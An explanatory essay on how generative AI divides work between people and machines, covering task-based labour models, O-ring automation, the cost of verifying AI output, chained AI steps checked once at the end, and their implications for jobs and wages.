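# Human work when AI does the execution: direction, checking and auditing, or displacement

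## How AI is used at work and what is left for people to do

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, code, images and analysis in response to instructions. Office workers quickly started using them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, at first as chatbots that answered one request at a time. By 2026, many people were also using AI agents, which work towards a goal over many steps, such as searching files and running code. About 55% of US workers have used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, such as writing, coding or looking for technical help, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

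Much of what AI does in these cases is execution, meaning that it produces the draft, the code, or the reply to a customer. Employers used to pay people to do this. Economists disagree about what those people will do instead and how many of them will have jobs. Most of the disagreement starts from a model of work developed before chatbots.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In that model, a job is a bundle of tasks, each with its own output, that one person happens to do. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give the example of a smartphone. Someone or something has to design it, make the chips, assemble the parts, manage the stock and sell it. Each task goes to some kind of worker or to a machine, and new technology changes which tasks go to which. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an economic model from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, sorts a nurse's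 tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates or creates.

Automation means AI completes a task and no person reviews the output. Augmentation means a person does the task with AI, or reviews what the AI made before anyone uses it. Displacement refers to jobs rather than tasks, and means a fall in employment, hiring or hours in some kind of work because AI does it.

For example, a data analyst at a supermarket chain might produce one report a week in five steps: defining the question, fetching the data, analysing it, drafting the report and presenting it to managers. Without AI, the analyst does all five. With a chatbot, the analyst might ask for a database query, correct a wrong column name in it, and do the rest by hand. With an agent, the analyst writes a page of instructions and gets back a draft with charts. The hours below are invented to show the arithmetic.

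| Step | Hours without AI | Who does it with an agent | Analyst's hours with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the question | 4 | Analyst | 4 |
| Fetch the data | 8 | AI, nobody checks | 0 |
| Analyse | 12 | AI, analyst checks | 4 |
| Draft the report | 10 | AI, analyst checks | 2 |
| Present it | 6 | Analyst | 6 |
| Total | 40 | | 16 |

AI has automated the fetching and augmented the analysis and drafting. Even if the AI were perfect and the analyst checked nothing, ten hours of defining and presenting would remain per report, limiting the analyst to four reports a week. Economists call steps like these bottlenecks, and they matter a lot for forecasts. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January edition of the Economic Index series on how people use Claude, estimated that the time savings it observed would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for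 a decade. That estimate assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one, which roughly means that fast tasks can partly make up for slow ones. At an elasticity of 0.5, where slow tasks limit the overall gain more, the estimate drops to between 0.7 and 0.9 points.

Bottlenecks also keep human labour valuable. The MIT economist David Autor asks whether anyone would miss workers if they all stayed home. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) considers two cases. If a group of *l* workers does a share α of the work that machines can't do, an extra worker adds α*Y*/*l* to total output *Y*, a contribution that grows with the economy. If machines can do everything, α falls to zero. There is still plenty of work, but it no longer matters whether people do it, and a worker is worth only the computing power that the worker saves.

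### Direction, review, audit and sign-off

Ten of the analyst's remaining sixteen hours go to oversight, which means directing AI, checking its output and taking responsibility for it. These tasks differ greatly in how much time they take and who can do them, though people often talk about oversight as one activity.

Direction is choosing the goal, the limits and the standard before the AI starts. A product manager at a software company does this for a living, with human engineers or with agents. It takes knowledge of what customers and colleagues need, and the time it takes depends little on how much output follows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On average people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and each round of instruction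 produced around 2,400 words of output. Knowing the subject helped: sessions in which the user came across as a novice at the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for users with intermediate or better knowledge. (Claude itself rated both the expertise and the success, from transcripts.)

Review, which economists also call verification, is checking a particular output before anyone uses it. For example, a senior software engineer reviews a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) before merging it. The reviewer needs much the same skill as someone who could have written the change, plus the patience to look for errors in work that seems fine. Review time grows with output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to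 read everything their agents write.

An auditor reviews work after it is done. An internal auditor at a bank, for example, pulls a sample of last quarter's loan files or traces how staff approved them, and must be independent of the people who approved them. The job requires skill in sampling, tracing a process and asking awkward questions. Because the hours depend on the size of the sample, one auditor can cover a very large volume of work, but finds mistakes only after the work has gone out.

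Sign-off means accepting legal or professional responsibility for an output, as when a licensed structural engineer signs the drawings for a bridge. The licence takes years to earn, and the engineer may lose it if the bridge fails. Signing takes seconds whether the review before it was long or short, and an employer in a hurry has a reason to keep the review short.

One person can hold several of these roles. The analyst directs and reviews, and a head of department may sign off the report without rerunning any of the calculations.

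### Why neither label settles what happens to jobs

Suppose the supermarket chain had ten analysts producing ten reports a week. At sixteen hours a report, four analysts can now produce the same ten. All four work with AI and check most of what it makes, so the work counts mostly as augmentation, even though six jobs are gone. If the chain wants 25 reports at the new price, all ten analysts stay, though AI now does most of what they used to do. One of the main disputes among economists is how much demand rises when output becomes cheaper.

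Acemoglu and colleagues warn against the word "augmenting" because, in their model, a technology that makes workers better at some of their current tasks can lower those workers' real wages, especially when demand for the tasks is inelastic, meaning that buyers don't want much more when the price falls. New tasks for people always raise wages in the model. They also compared 500 groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose 8.5% and its hours rose 26%. These figures come from a period of automation by robots and office software, and they compare groups with each other, so they don't measure the effect on total employment. But they do suggest that automation usually hurts the people whose tasks it takes, and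 that what happens to them in the end depends on whether new tasks arrive.

The same job can be exposed to both automation and augmentation. In *Beyond the Binary*, Sigelman, Francis and colleagues (2026) examined the skills employers ask for in millions of job postings. Skills exposed to automation were 16% more likely than baseline skills to see demand decline, while skills exposed to augmentation were 7% more likely to see it increase. The jobs most exposed to automation were also the most exposed to augmentation.

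Displacement can also happen without anyone losing a job. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. People displaced this way were never offered a job, so they don't appear in layoff counts.

Autor distinguishes between AI taking the expert tasks in a job and AI taking the supporting ones. A taxi driver's knowledge of the streets used to keep most people out of the trade, but satellite navigation made it unnecessary, and with ride-hailing anyone with a car and a licence could compete. When technology removes expert tasks in this way, wages tend to fall while employment can grow, because more people qualify. In accounting, software removed supporting tasks such as adding up columns, and the expertise remained. In that case, the experts who remain may earn more, but there may be fewer of them.

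Anthropic tried a rough version of this on its own data, using years of schooling as a measure of expertise. If the tasks that people already bring to Claude are removed, travel agents lose itinerary planning (13.5 years) and keep collecting payments (11.5 years), while property managers lose record-keeping and keep negotiations. By the logic above, travel agents would become more numerous and worse paid, and property managers would become fewer and better paid. Anthropic admits that schooling is a weak measure of expertise, since wiring a circuit breaker scores low on it but is plainly expert work.

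An AI exposure score, which measures how much of an occupation AI could do or speed up, can't distinguish these cases. One kind, a theoretical score, is based on a judgement of what a language model can do, and would count all thirty hours of the analyst's three middle steps, or 75% of the job. Anthropic's research on labour market impacts uses an "observed" score, which counts a task only if enough people already use Claude for it at work. It gives automated use full weight and augmentative use half, then averages across tasks, weighting each by the time it takes. The analyst's eight hours of fetching would count in full and the 22 hours of analysis and drafting at half, which makes 19 hours out of 40, or 47.5%. Neither score shows whether those steps were the expert part of the job, and Autor says explicitly that exposure is not enough to determine this.

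### How people and AI divide the work now

The most-cited figures on the split between augmentation and automation come from Anthropic's Economic Index. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic had Claude classify a million conversations held on Claude.ai in one week of November 2025. Claude classified 52% as augmentation and 45% as automation. A year earlier, augmentation was at 56% according to Anthropic, though Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* gives 57%. In August 2025 automation was ahead, by roughly 49% to 47%, but it then fell back, perhaps because new product features encouraged more back-and-forth. *Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), found that augmentation on the site had risen slightly again in February; the trade site PPC Land puts it at 53%.

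This does not show that people still do half the work, because only 46% of the November conversations concerned work at all, and the site is only one way of using Claude. The other conversations were about coursework and personal matters. Businesses also connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, and about three quarters of that traffic was automation in November, though the share fell sharply by February. Coding has also been moving from the site to agents. The June edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a typical chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of exchange, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human instruction.

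The Anthropic Economic Index counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth or keeps sending the output back for changes. Users who keep asking for changes are clearly reviewing the output. Those who hand over a task may spend an hour checking the result after closing the window, or may forward it unread, and the transcript would be the same. The Index's split between automation and augmentation therefore doesn't show whether a person checked the work.

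For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July about ten common work tasks. One in five said that AI now does most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most frequent was data analysis, at 7.1% of respondents. Workers rarely handed a task over to AI completely or almost completely. The share who did was 10% among people who design software and below 7% for every other task. Where AI did most or all of a task, workers reported saving time in 53% of cases, and roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

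Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. The outputs may have been good, or workers may not have checked them carefully; Epoch AI notes that light editing does not measure quality. The sample also includes only people with jobs, so it leaves out anyone who lost work to AI and hasn't found more. Payroll records are better evidence about employment and hiring.

### Four views of what comes next

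These figures are compatible with quite different futures, and four views dominate the debate. The first is that as AI makes execution cheaper, direction and checking will become the scarce and well-paid part of work, and people will move into it. The second is that oversight will employ far too few people to replace the jobs lost, partly because AI can run a chain of consecutive steps with a single human check at the end. The third is that organisations change slowly and cheaper output will raise demand, so employment will hold while the tasks within jobs shift. The fourth is that much of the checking will be nominal, done by people without the time or authority to overrule the AI, and that the jobs built around it will be worse than the ones they replace.

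## The view that direction and checking become the valuable human work

When one input to a product becomes cheap, the inputs that go with it often become more valuable. Economists who hold the first view expect this to happen to direction and checking. The best support for this comes from two models from early 2026. In one, people do their remaining tasks better because they have more time for them. In the other, AI output is worth little until somebody checks it, which takes human time.

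### Fewer tasks, done better

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, build on a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Kremer named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the worker has to do every task well for the result to be worth much, so output is the product of the tasks' qualities, not their sum.

Suppose a lawyer's job has four tasks: reading documents, researching precedents, interviewing the client and planning the strategy. The lawyer does each at a quality of 0.7, where 1 is perfect, so output is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. AI then takes over the reading and the research at a quality of 0.8. The lawyer spends the freed hours on the client and the strategy, and both rise to 0.9. Output is now 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52. (These numbers are invented.)

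Most of that gain comes from the lawyer spending the freed time on the other two tasks. Without that, output would have reached only 0.31. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Because of it, AI can help even where it is worse than the person it replaces. With the lawyer at 0.9 on the other two tasks, AI at 0.55 would still raise output above the original 0.24.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the general version. A worker has *h* hours to spread over *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is a constant *a* times the hours spent on it. Spread evenly, the hours give each task a quality of *q* = *ah*/*n*, and total output is *q*^*n*. If machines do *k* of the tasks at quality θ, the worker has *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours for each of the others. Output then rises whenever

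θ > *q* × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*)

The second factor is always below one, so a machine can be somewhat worse than the worker and still be good enough. When half the tasks are automated, the factor is exactly one half, so the machine only has to be half as good as the worker was. This very lenient threshold comes from assuming that doubling the hours spent on a task doubles its quality. In most jobs, though, the tenth hour on a task adds less than the first, which is why the lawyer above goes from 0.7 to 0.9 rather than 1.4.

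The remaining tasks also matter more. Improving the strategy by 0.01 added 0.0034 to output before automation and adds 0.0058 after it, because the strategy is now multiplied by better work on the other tasks. Wages can therefore rise when AI takes over part of a job. For the same reason, automating one task changes the return on automating the others, so a firm may automate nothing for a long time while AI steadily improves, then automate several tasks at once.

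### What happens to exposure scores

This lawyer's exposure score would be 50%, since AI can do two of the four tasks. People often take such a score to mean that half the jobs will disappear. Adding up tasks this way assumes that automating one doesn't affect the others. Gans and Goldfarb argue that the scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well raises the value of doing the others well.

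As with the supermarket's analysts, the number of jobs also depends on demand. In the example, each lawyer now produces about 2.16 times as much as before. If clients want no more legal work than before, 46 lawyers can do what 100 did, and slightly more jobs are lost than the exposure score implied. This calculation treats better work and more work as interchangeable, which is a rough approximation. Imas puts the dividing line at a demand elasticity of one, so the firm ends up hiring if a 10% fall in price raises sales by more than 10%.

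Gans raises the same issue in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discussing a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. That last tenth could expand to fill the day, but a workforce that spends all its time on it could produce roughly ten times as much, and the extra output would need buyers. Gans accepts that lawyers might instead have less work. He treats an exposure score as a guide to where to look, and says a forecast must also account for which tasks are left, who can do them and how demand responds.

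The O-ring argument also implies that some jobs are much safer than others. Imas compares a management consultant with a long-haul truck driver. The consultant does seven or eight different things, from data analysis to calming clients, and AI that drafts the slides leaves more time for the rest. Language models can do more of the consultant's work than the driver's, so the consultant has the higher exposure score. But the driver mostly drives, so a reliable self-driving truck would remove nearly all of that job.

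### When AI can do the last human task

Suppose AI does three of the lawyer's tasks at 0.8, and the lawyer, with the whole week for strategy, reaches 0.95. Output is 0.49. As long as no machine can plan a strategy, output without the lawyer is zero, so the lawyer is in a strong position to negotiate higher pay. Once AI can plan strategy at 0.8 too, the firm can get 0.41 without the lawyer. The lawyer now adds only 0.08, and keeps the job only if that gain is worth more than the salary minus the cost of the software.

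Gans calls the effect on wages at this stage "less predictable", because the worker's contribution may still be growing while the firm's alternative gets better.

Firms also gain most from automating the last task. Imas imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. The firm saves the worker's entire wage if no human tasks remain, but still needs the worker if 19 do. A reader commenting on Imas's post inferred that professionals should expect their value to climb for years and then collapse with little warning, whereas jobs made of separable tasks would shrink gradually. This seems right to the extent that the O-ring model is right, and it means rising pay today is weak evidence that a job is safe.

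The outcome is less severe for workers if human tasks become rarer without ever running out. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income can survive even as the share of tasks that need people approaches zero, but only if AI and capital raise the value of the remaining human work fast enough to make up for the lost tasks.

Automation may also make work less meaningful while people are still doing it, according to *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026). Workers bear some of this loss unless wages rise enough to compensate for it. A developer can even profit from demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, because the demonstration lowers the value of the human alternative.

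### The cost of doing work and the cost of checking it

The O-ring argument applies to any task that AI leaves to people, such as negotiating or proofreading. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking in particular will hold the economy back. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Their model compares two costs.

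The cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify a task is

wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was good. It is milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict how something will turn out. In this model, the checker is responsible until the result is known, so a long delay makes checking expensive even if reading the output takes an hour.

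Hiring better experts doesn't always lower the cost of checking. An expert who works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour raises the cost of a check by half. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease".

A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the human wage, and checks the output if it can afford to. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

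For example, suppose an economy has 100 tasks of equal size. AI can do 60 of them cheaply and people can afford to check 50, but only 35 are in both groups. The measurability gap is 10 percentage points and the verifiable share is 35%. If computing power grows until AI can do all 100 tasks cheaply, but people can still afford to check only 50, the gap widens to 50 points and the verifiable share rises to 50%. After that, only cheaper checking can raise the share.

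Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a poor measure of danger. At the start of the example, AI could do 25 tasks that nobody could afford to check, but the gap was only 10 points because it subtracts the 15 tasks that people could check but AI couldn't do.

In the model, AI work counts as productive only if it falls in the verifiable share. Some of the rest uses up resources without producing what people wanted. This assumption is too harsh where mistakes are rare and do little harm. An unchecked AI translation of a restaurant menu, for example, can still help a diner order lunch. Such work has real value, so the economy needs checkers less than the model implies.

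### Four zones of work

The two costs divide work into four zones. Catalini and colleagues also assign a kind of worker to each combination of costs.

| Zone | AI can do it cheaply | People can afford to check it | Example | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program that has to pass a set of tests | Almost none |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A huge codebase that passes its tests but hides a security flaw | Liability underwriter |
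| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe | Director |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing a start-up that will succeed or fail in ten years | "Meaning maker" |

The last column fits loosely, because plumbers don't direct anyone and the "meaning makers" are people such as live performers and craftspeople, whose customers pay partly for human attention.

Where checks are cheap, AI does both the work and the checking, and wages fall to the cost of computing. The well-paid checking jobs are in the runaway risk zone, where by definition a check costs more than firms will spend. Those jobs exist only if something makes firms spend more, which in the paper is mostly liability law, regulation and insurance.

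### Human intent, machine execution, human underwriting

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to have three layers, like a sandwich. Directors at the top turn a vague aim into goals and limits, AI agents in the middle do the work, and liability underwriters at the bottom look for hidden faults and answer for the result. Underwriting means accepting a risk for a price, so this last role combines review and audit with sign-off.

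At an engineering firm, for example, a director might set a footbridge's budget, load and appearance. Agents would then produce the designs and calculations. A licensed engineer would test the assumptions most likely to be wrong, have the agents redo some of the work, and sign the design, providing the guarantee that the client is mainly paying for.

Some companies already sell something like this. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched a voice agent that comes with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certified the agent after it was tested with simulated attacks, which gave insurers some idea of how often it fails.

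The gains in this model go to a fairly small group. One very good expert can oversee a large fleet of agents, so firms compete for the best experts and have little use for average ones. Managers who mainly coordinate other people lose out. Companies gain if they have enough capital to pay claims, as do those with long records of what has gone wrong, such as banks and insurers. In the O-ring model, the gains are spread more widely, to anyone whose job has many connected tasks and whose customers want more of the output.

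Even the top experts' positions are insecure, because their corrections become training data for the next AI system and the junior work that used to produce new experts disappears. The claim that underwriters will earn a lot is less well supported than the rest of the paper, because Catalini and colleagues take wages and checking budgets as given in their core model and argue for the high pay separately and more informally.

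### Why firms may skip the check

Catalini and colleagues themselves warn that firms may profit from using AI output that nobody has checked. Suppose a check costs $100 and removes a 1% chance of $20,000 in damage. The check is worth doing because it prevents $200 of damage on average. But if the firm expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage, with the rest falling on other people, the check saves the firm an average of $50, so the firm skips it to avoid spending $100.

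Wu (2026) calls unchecked work a hidden debt in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a town hall held by a California state senator. The examples include Zillow, the US property company, whose home-buying business collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses. Zillow bore much of the resulting loss itself, but the incentive to check is weaker when losses fall on customers or strangers, or arrive years later.

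Firms also underinvest in checking because others share the benefits. A company that works out how to test a medical chatbot creates methods and precedents that its competitors can use. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to fund shared checking tools and make firms pay for the harm they cause, through strict liability or compulsory insurance. Without such measures, there could be few paid checkers despite an enormous need for checking.

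### Whether tasks really depend on each other

The O-ring result depends on tasks being complements. That is plausible for a surgeon or a cook, but much less so for someone who answers sixty unrelated customer emails a day. If AI answers forty of them, the other twenty don't become more valuable, and the employer probably needs fewer people.

Whether tasks are complements can also depend on what an employer knows about its staff. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm that does not know which tasks its workers prefer. Tasks are substitutes when this hidden information matters little, so automating one reduces the surplus that workers generate, but they can become complements when it matters a lot.

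People also do not necessarily keep the tasks they do best. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) presents a model in which every step is essential, yet a firm may give AI a step that people do better because AI already does the steps around it. In the paper's data, AI is indeed more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

The focus mechanism also depends on workers keeping the hours they save and spending them on their other tasks. An employer can instead cut the hours, double the caseload, or redefine the job. Gans describes a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could broaden the radiologists' role to cover advising other doctors and monitoring the AI, or it could leave them the advising and hire a specialist for the monitoring. If it hires the specialist, checking becomes valuable work for someone other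 than the radiologists.

### Whether human checking stays necessary

Radiology is the favourite example of people who think direction and checking will become the valuable human work. Imas counts more than 870 AI tools for radiology with US regulatory approval, and describes them as helping radiologists, not replacing them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist quoted in Willison (2025), points out that the profession is growing even though nobody seems to have identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI. He suspects that lists of tasks leave out much of what people do at work, especially when the person making the list doesn't know the job well.

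West (2025) gives a simpler explanation in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, that the law prohibits patients from using AI in place of a human radiologist. Both explanations could be true. But if the law is the main reason, radiology is weak evidence about jobs like marketing or software testing, where a firm can drop the human check whenever it likes.

The value of human checking also depends on the tool's design. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses CheXpert, an AI system that reads chest X-rays. When CheXpert and a radiologist disagreed, the radiologist could only choose between the two diagnoses. A tool that let the radiologist work through the disagreement with it might have led to a third diagnosis, and the radiologist's time would have been worth more.

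In the model of Catalini and colleagues, human checking stays scarce partly by definition. If a computer can run a check, such as a software test, they reclassify it as execution, so human checking is whatever remains, however little that is. Their substantive claim is a forecast that the remainder will stay large, which the equations can't establish.

### Whether AI can take over judgement

An older argument for human work relies on judgement, meaning deciding how much each outcome matters, instead of checking. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) treated AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which means estimating how likely something is.

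For example, a bank's AI estimates a 2% chance that a $500 card payment is fraudulent. Approving the payment costs the bank $10 on average. If turning away an honest customer costs $20 in goodwill, declining costs $19.60 on average, and the bank should approve. If turning one away costs only $5, declining costs $4.90, and the bank should decline. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the right decision depends on a judgement about how much goodwill the bank would lose. As the price of prediction falls, more decisions of this kind are made, which increases demand for judgement.

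Agrawal and colleagues later separated the judgement needed to spot an opportunity from the judgement needed to weigh the results. According to Catalini and colleagues, Agrawal's group concluded that better AI makes flexible human judgement more valuable and full automation less likely.

Catalini and colleagues disagree, because they expect agents to learn both kinds. For instance, an agent could learn a lot about how much a bank values goodwill from the bank's past decisions. They think the lasting limit is human time, because a manager who recognises good work on sight can judge one agent's output but not the output of a hundred agents at once.

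Anthropic found that users of its programming agent still make most of the planning decisions, but this doesn't show whether AI could have made them acceptably.

The argument that AI will learn judgement also applies to checking. AI that can learn a bank's priorities from its records can probably learn many of its auditors' reasons for rejecting things. Liability is harder to hand over, because somebody has to pay when things go wrong, however good the software is. But a company can cover that liability with capital and insurance, and may not need to employ many people to do it.

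## The view that oversight will employ too few people to replace the jobs lost

People who hold this view usually accept that somebody will have to direct AI and check its work. But they doubt that this will employ many people, because one check can cover a lot of work. They overlap with the people the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace much of white-collar labour within about a decade.

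Demirer and colleagues give the clearest explanation of how oversight work could shrink. Their model shows how few human hours a given amount of output might need. They don't forecast total employment, and they hold the list of steps in each product fixed, so new kinds of work can't appear in the model.

### One check at the end of a chain

In the model, making a product takes a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can attempt it while a person checks the result and sends it back until it is right. When AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one's output. Demirer and colleagues call this run an AI chain. They class its last step as augmented and the others as automated.

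On average, the human time that a chain takes is

time for one check / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where each *q* is the chance that AI gets that step right. The time for a check includes writing the instructions. It depends only on the last step, so it stays the same however long the chain is. Dividing by the chance of success accounts for the retries: if an attempt succeeds half the time, a person has to check two attempts on average.

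Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person 30 minutes, and a check takes 10 minutes. The table gives the human minutes needed at different levels of AI reliability. (These numbers are invented.)

| Chance that AI gets each step right | Person does everything | Person checks every step | Person checks only the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| 70% | 90 | 43 | 29 |
| 90% | 90 | 33 | 14 |
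| 99% | 90 | 30 | 10 |

If each step has a 50% chance of going right, checking only at the end is a bad idea, because all three steps go right only one time in eight. At 90%, all three go right 73% of the time, and one check at the end takes less than half as long as checking every step.

The time saved grows with the length of the chain. Ten steps of this kind would take a person five hours. At 99% reliability, one check at the end would take about 11 minutes on average, hardly more than for three steps. Buyers would have to want 27 times as much output to keep the same number of people busy.

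Suppose the middle step of the three takes a person only 4 minutes. At 90% reliability, having AI do that step alone takes about 11 minutes of human checking. If the firm assigns each step separately to whichever takes less human time, the person does the middle step, AI does the first and third with a check each, and the total human time is 26 minutes. Leaving all three steps to AI still takes only 14 minutes, because the work then needs one check instead of two. The firm would leave the middle step to AI even if AI got it right only half the time.

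Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example. AI gets the middle step right only 30% of the time, and checking its repeated attempts would take a person about twice as long as doing the step. But the step before it is very slow for people and easy for AI. Chaining all three steps takes 15.6 units of human time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever of the two, person or AI, requires less human time for that step alone.

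### Sudden changes and less skilled overseers

In this model, AI can improve for a long time before a firm reorganises. In the original example with three 30-minute steps, the firm uses no AI until reliability reaches 33%. Between 33% and 50%, a person checks every step. Between 50% and 62%, chaining two steps and checking the other separately takes the least time, and above 62% a single check at the end is enough. Each extra percentage point of reliability saves about 1.1 minutes just below 62% and about 2.1 minutes just above it.

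A manager who has seen small gains from several generations of AI could therefore be wrong to expect small gains from the next one. The O-ring model also predicts that firms will automate in bursts, though for a different reason. A burst is harder on workers than a gradual decline because many lose the same kind of work at once.

The overseer may also need less skill. Demirer and colleagues assume that in the long run a job's wage rises with the total skill its tasks require. If each of the three steps needs a skill that adds $10 to the hourly wage, a worker who does all three by hand earns $30 an hour, and the 90 minutes cost $45. The overseer of a chain needs only the skill to check the last step. If that skill is worth $10 an hour, the labour cost falls to about $2.30.

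If the overseer has to understand all three steps to tell whether the result is right, the pay stays at $30 an hour and the labour cost is about $6.90. The firm still saves most of the money and needs the same few minutes of human time. The level of skill overseers need, which is disputed, therefore affects their pay much more than their number. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete for the best experts.

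There is some evidence that automation hurts workers when it takes over the expert part of their job. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes research by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who used hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries to separate automation that raises the expertise a job needs from automation that lowers it. Only the second kind predicted stagnant wages and job losses. The comparison has limited statistical power because it covers only 39 countries.

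### How a senior job can survive without the junior one

Firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. Splitting work among specialists means the firm doesn't pay for skills that sit idle, but every hand-off takes time because the next worker has to find out what has been done. Demirer and colleagues give the example of professors who wipe their own boards. A cheaper worker could do it, but finding and briefing one mid-lecture would cost more than it saves. AI can reduce the skill that jobs require, which favors broader jobs, and the time that hand-offs take, which favors narrower ones, so their model doesn't predict which way jobs will change.

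Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, studies a similar trade-off in a labour market where a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Automating a task inside a job splits the job if the machine has standardised interfaces, but a mid-level job can widen if running the machine takes context that the worker already has. AI can also change job boundaries without automating any task, by making it easier for one worker to pick up where another stopped.

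Gans also finds that the advantages of keeping tasks together can preserve a top job even as the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. For example, a senior lawyer might plan a case while a junior reads the documents. Once AI can read them, the senior lawyer can instruct it and check its summary, because they know what the case depends on. The senior lawyer then does slightly more checking, and the junior is no longer needed.

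In this example, a well-paid expert does the oversight, but it doesn't create a job because it takes up a few hours of one that already existed. The senior lawyer may not earn more for it either. In Gans's model, wages depend on the most expert task in a job, which here is still planning the case, so the lawyer's pay would change only if the market price of that expertise did.

### Whether chains appear in the data

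To test their model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know the order in which people do tasks. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists about 18,000 tasks but not their order, so they used a language model to arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence. Their second dataset comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, a business research group whose members recorded 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, in the order people actually do them.

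Anthropic's data on Claude conversations showed which O\*NET tasks people use AI for. Demirer and colleagues matched each business step to the most similar O\*NET task. Under this rough matching, only 4% of the business steps counted as done with AI, compared with 13% of the O\*NET tasks.

In the first test, AI did neighbouring steps more often than would happen by chance. The average run of AI steps was 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when Demirer and colleagues shuffled the steps 1,000 times. But an average of 1.45 means that more than half of the O\*NET runs were a single step, so long chains were rare.

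The second test compared 10,708 similar tasks that appear in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before it did, and the increase was about the same if the task just after it did. Part of this reflects differences between occupations. In comparisons within occupation groups or within types of activity, the effect fell to 4–6 points, and tasks two places away made almost no difference.

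Demirer and colleagues' third test was whether people use less AI when the steps that suit it are scattered. In the business processes, a one standard deviation increase in their measure of scattering was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In O\*NET the effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. This may be because the language model's estimates of task order are too rough, but the result is still supported only by the business processes, the smaller and more thinly labelled dataset.

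These correlations only partly support the model. Demirer and colleagues treat automated and augmented tasks alike in the tests, so the results are evidence that AI work clusters, but not that people skip the checks in between, which is what would reduce employment. On the other hand, the conversations come from a 2025 study of a chatbot, and coding agents probably run much longer chains, since Anthropic found that a typical agent session that produces a blog post contains one human instruction.

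### When computers can do all the work that matters

The argument from chains concerns AI that still makes mistakes and needs a person at the end of the chain. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the much longer run, when computers can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

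As in Autor's case where machines can do everything, wages then settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. If the computing power needed to reproduce an hour of an auditor's work costs $12, the auditor earns about $12 an hour, even if the audit prevents millions in losses. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, but workers don't necessarily become poorer. If total wages stay at $10 trillion while income from computing grows from $10 trillion to $90 trillion, labour's share falls from 50% to 10%.

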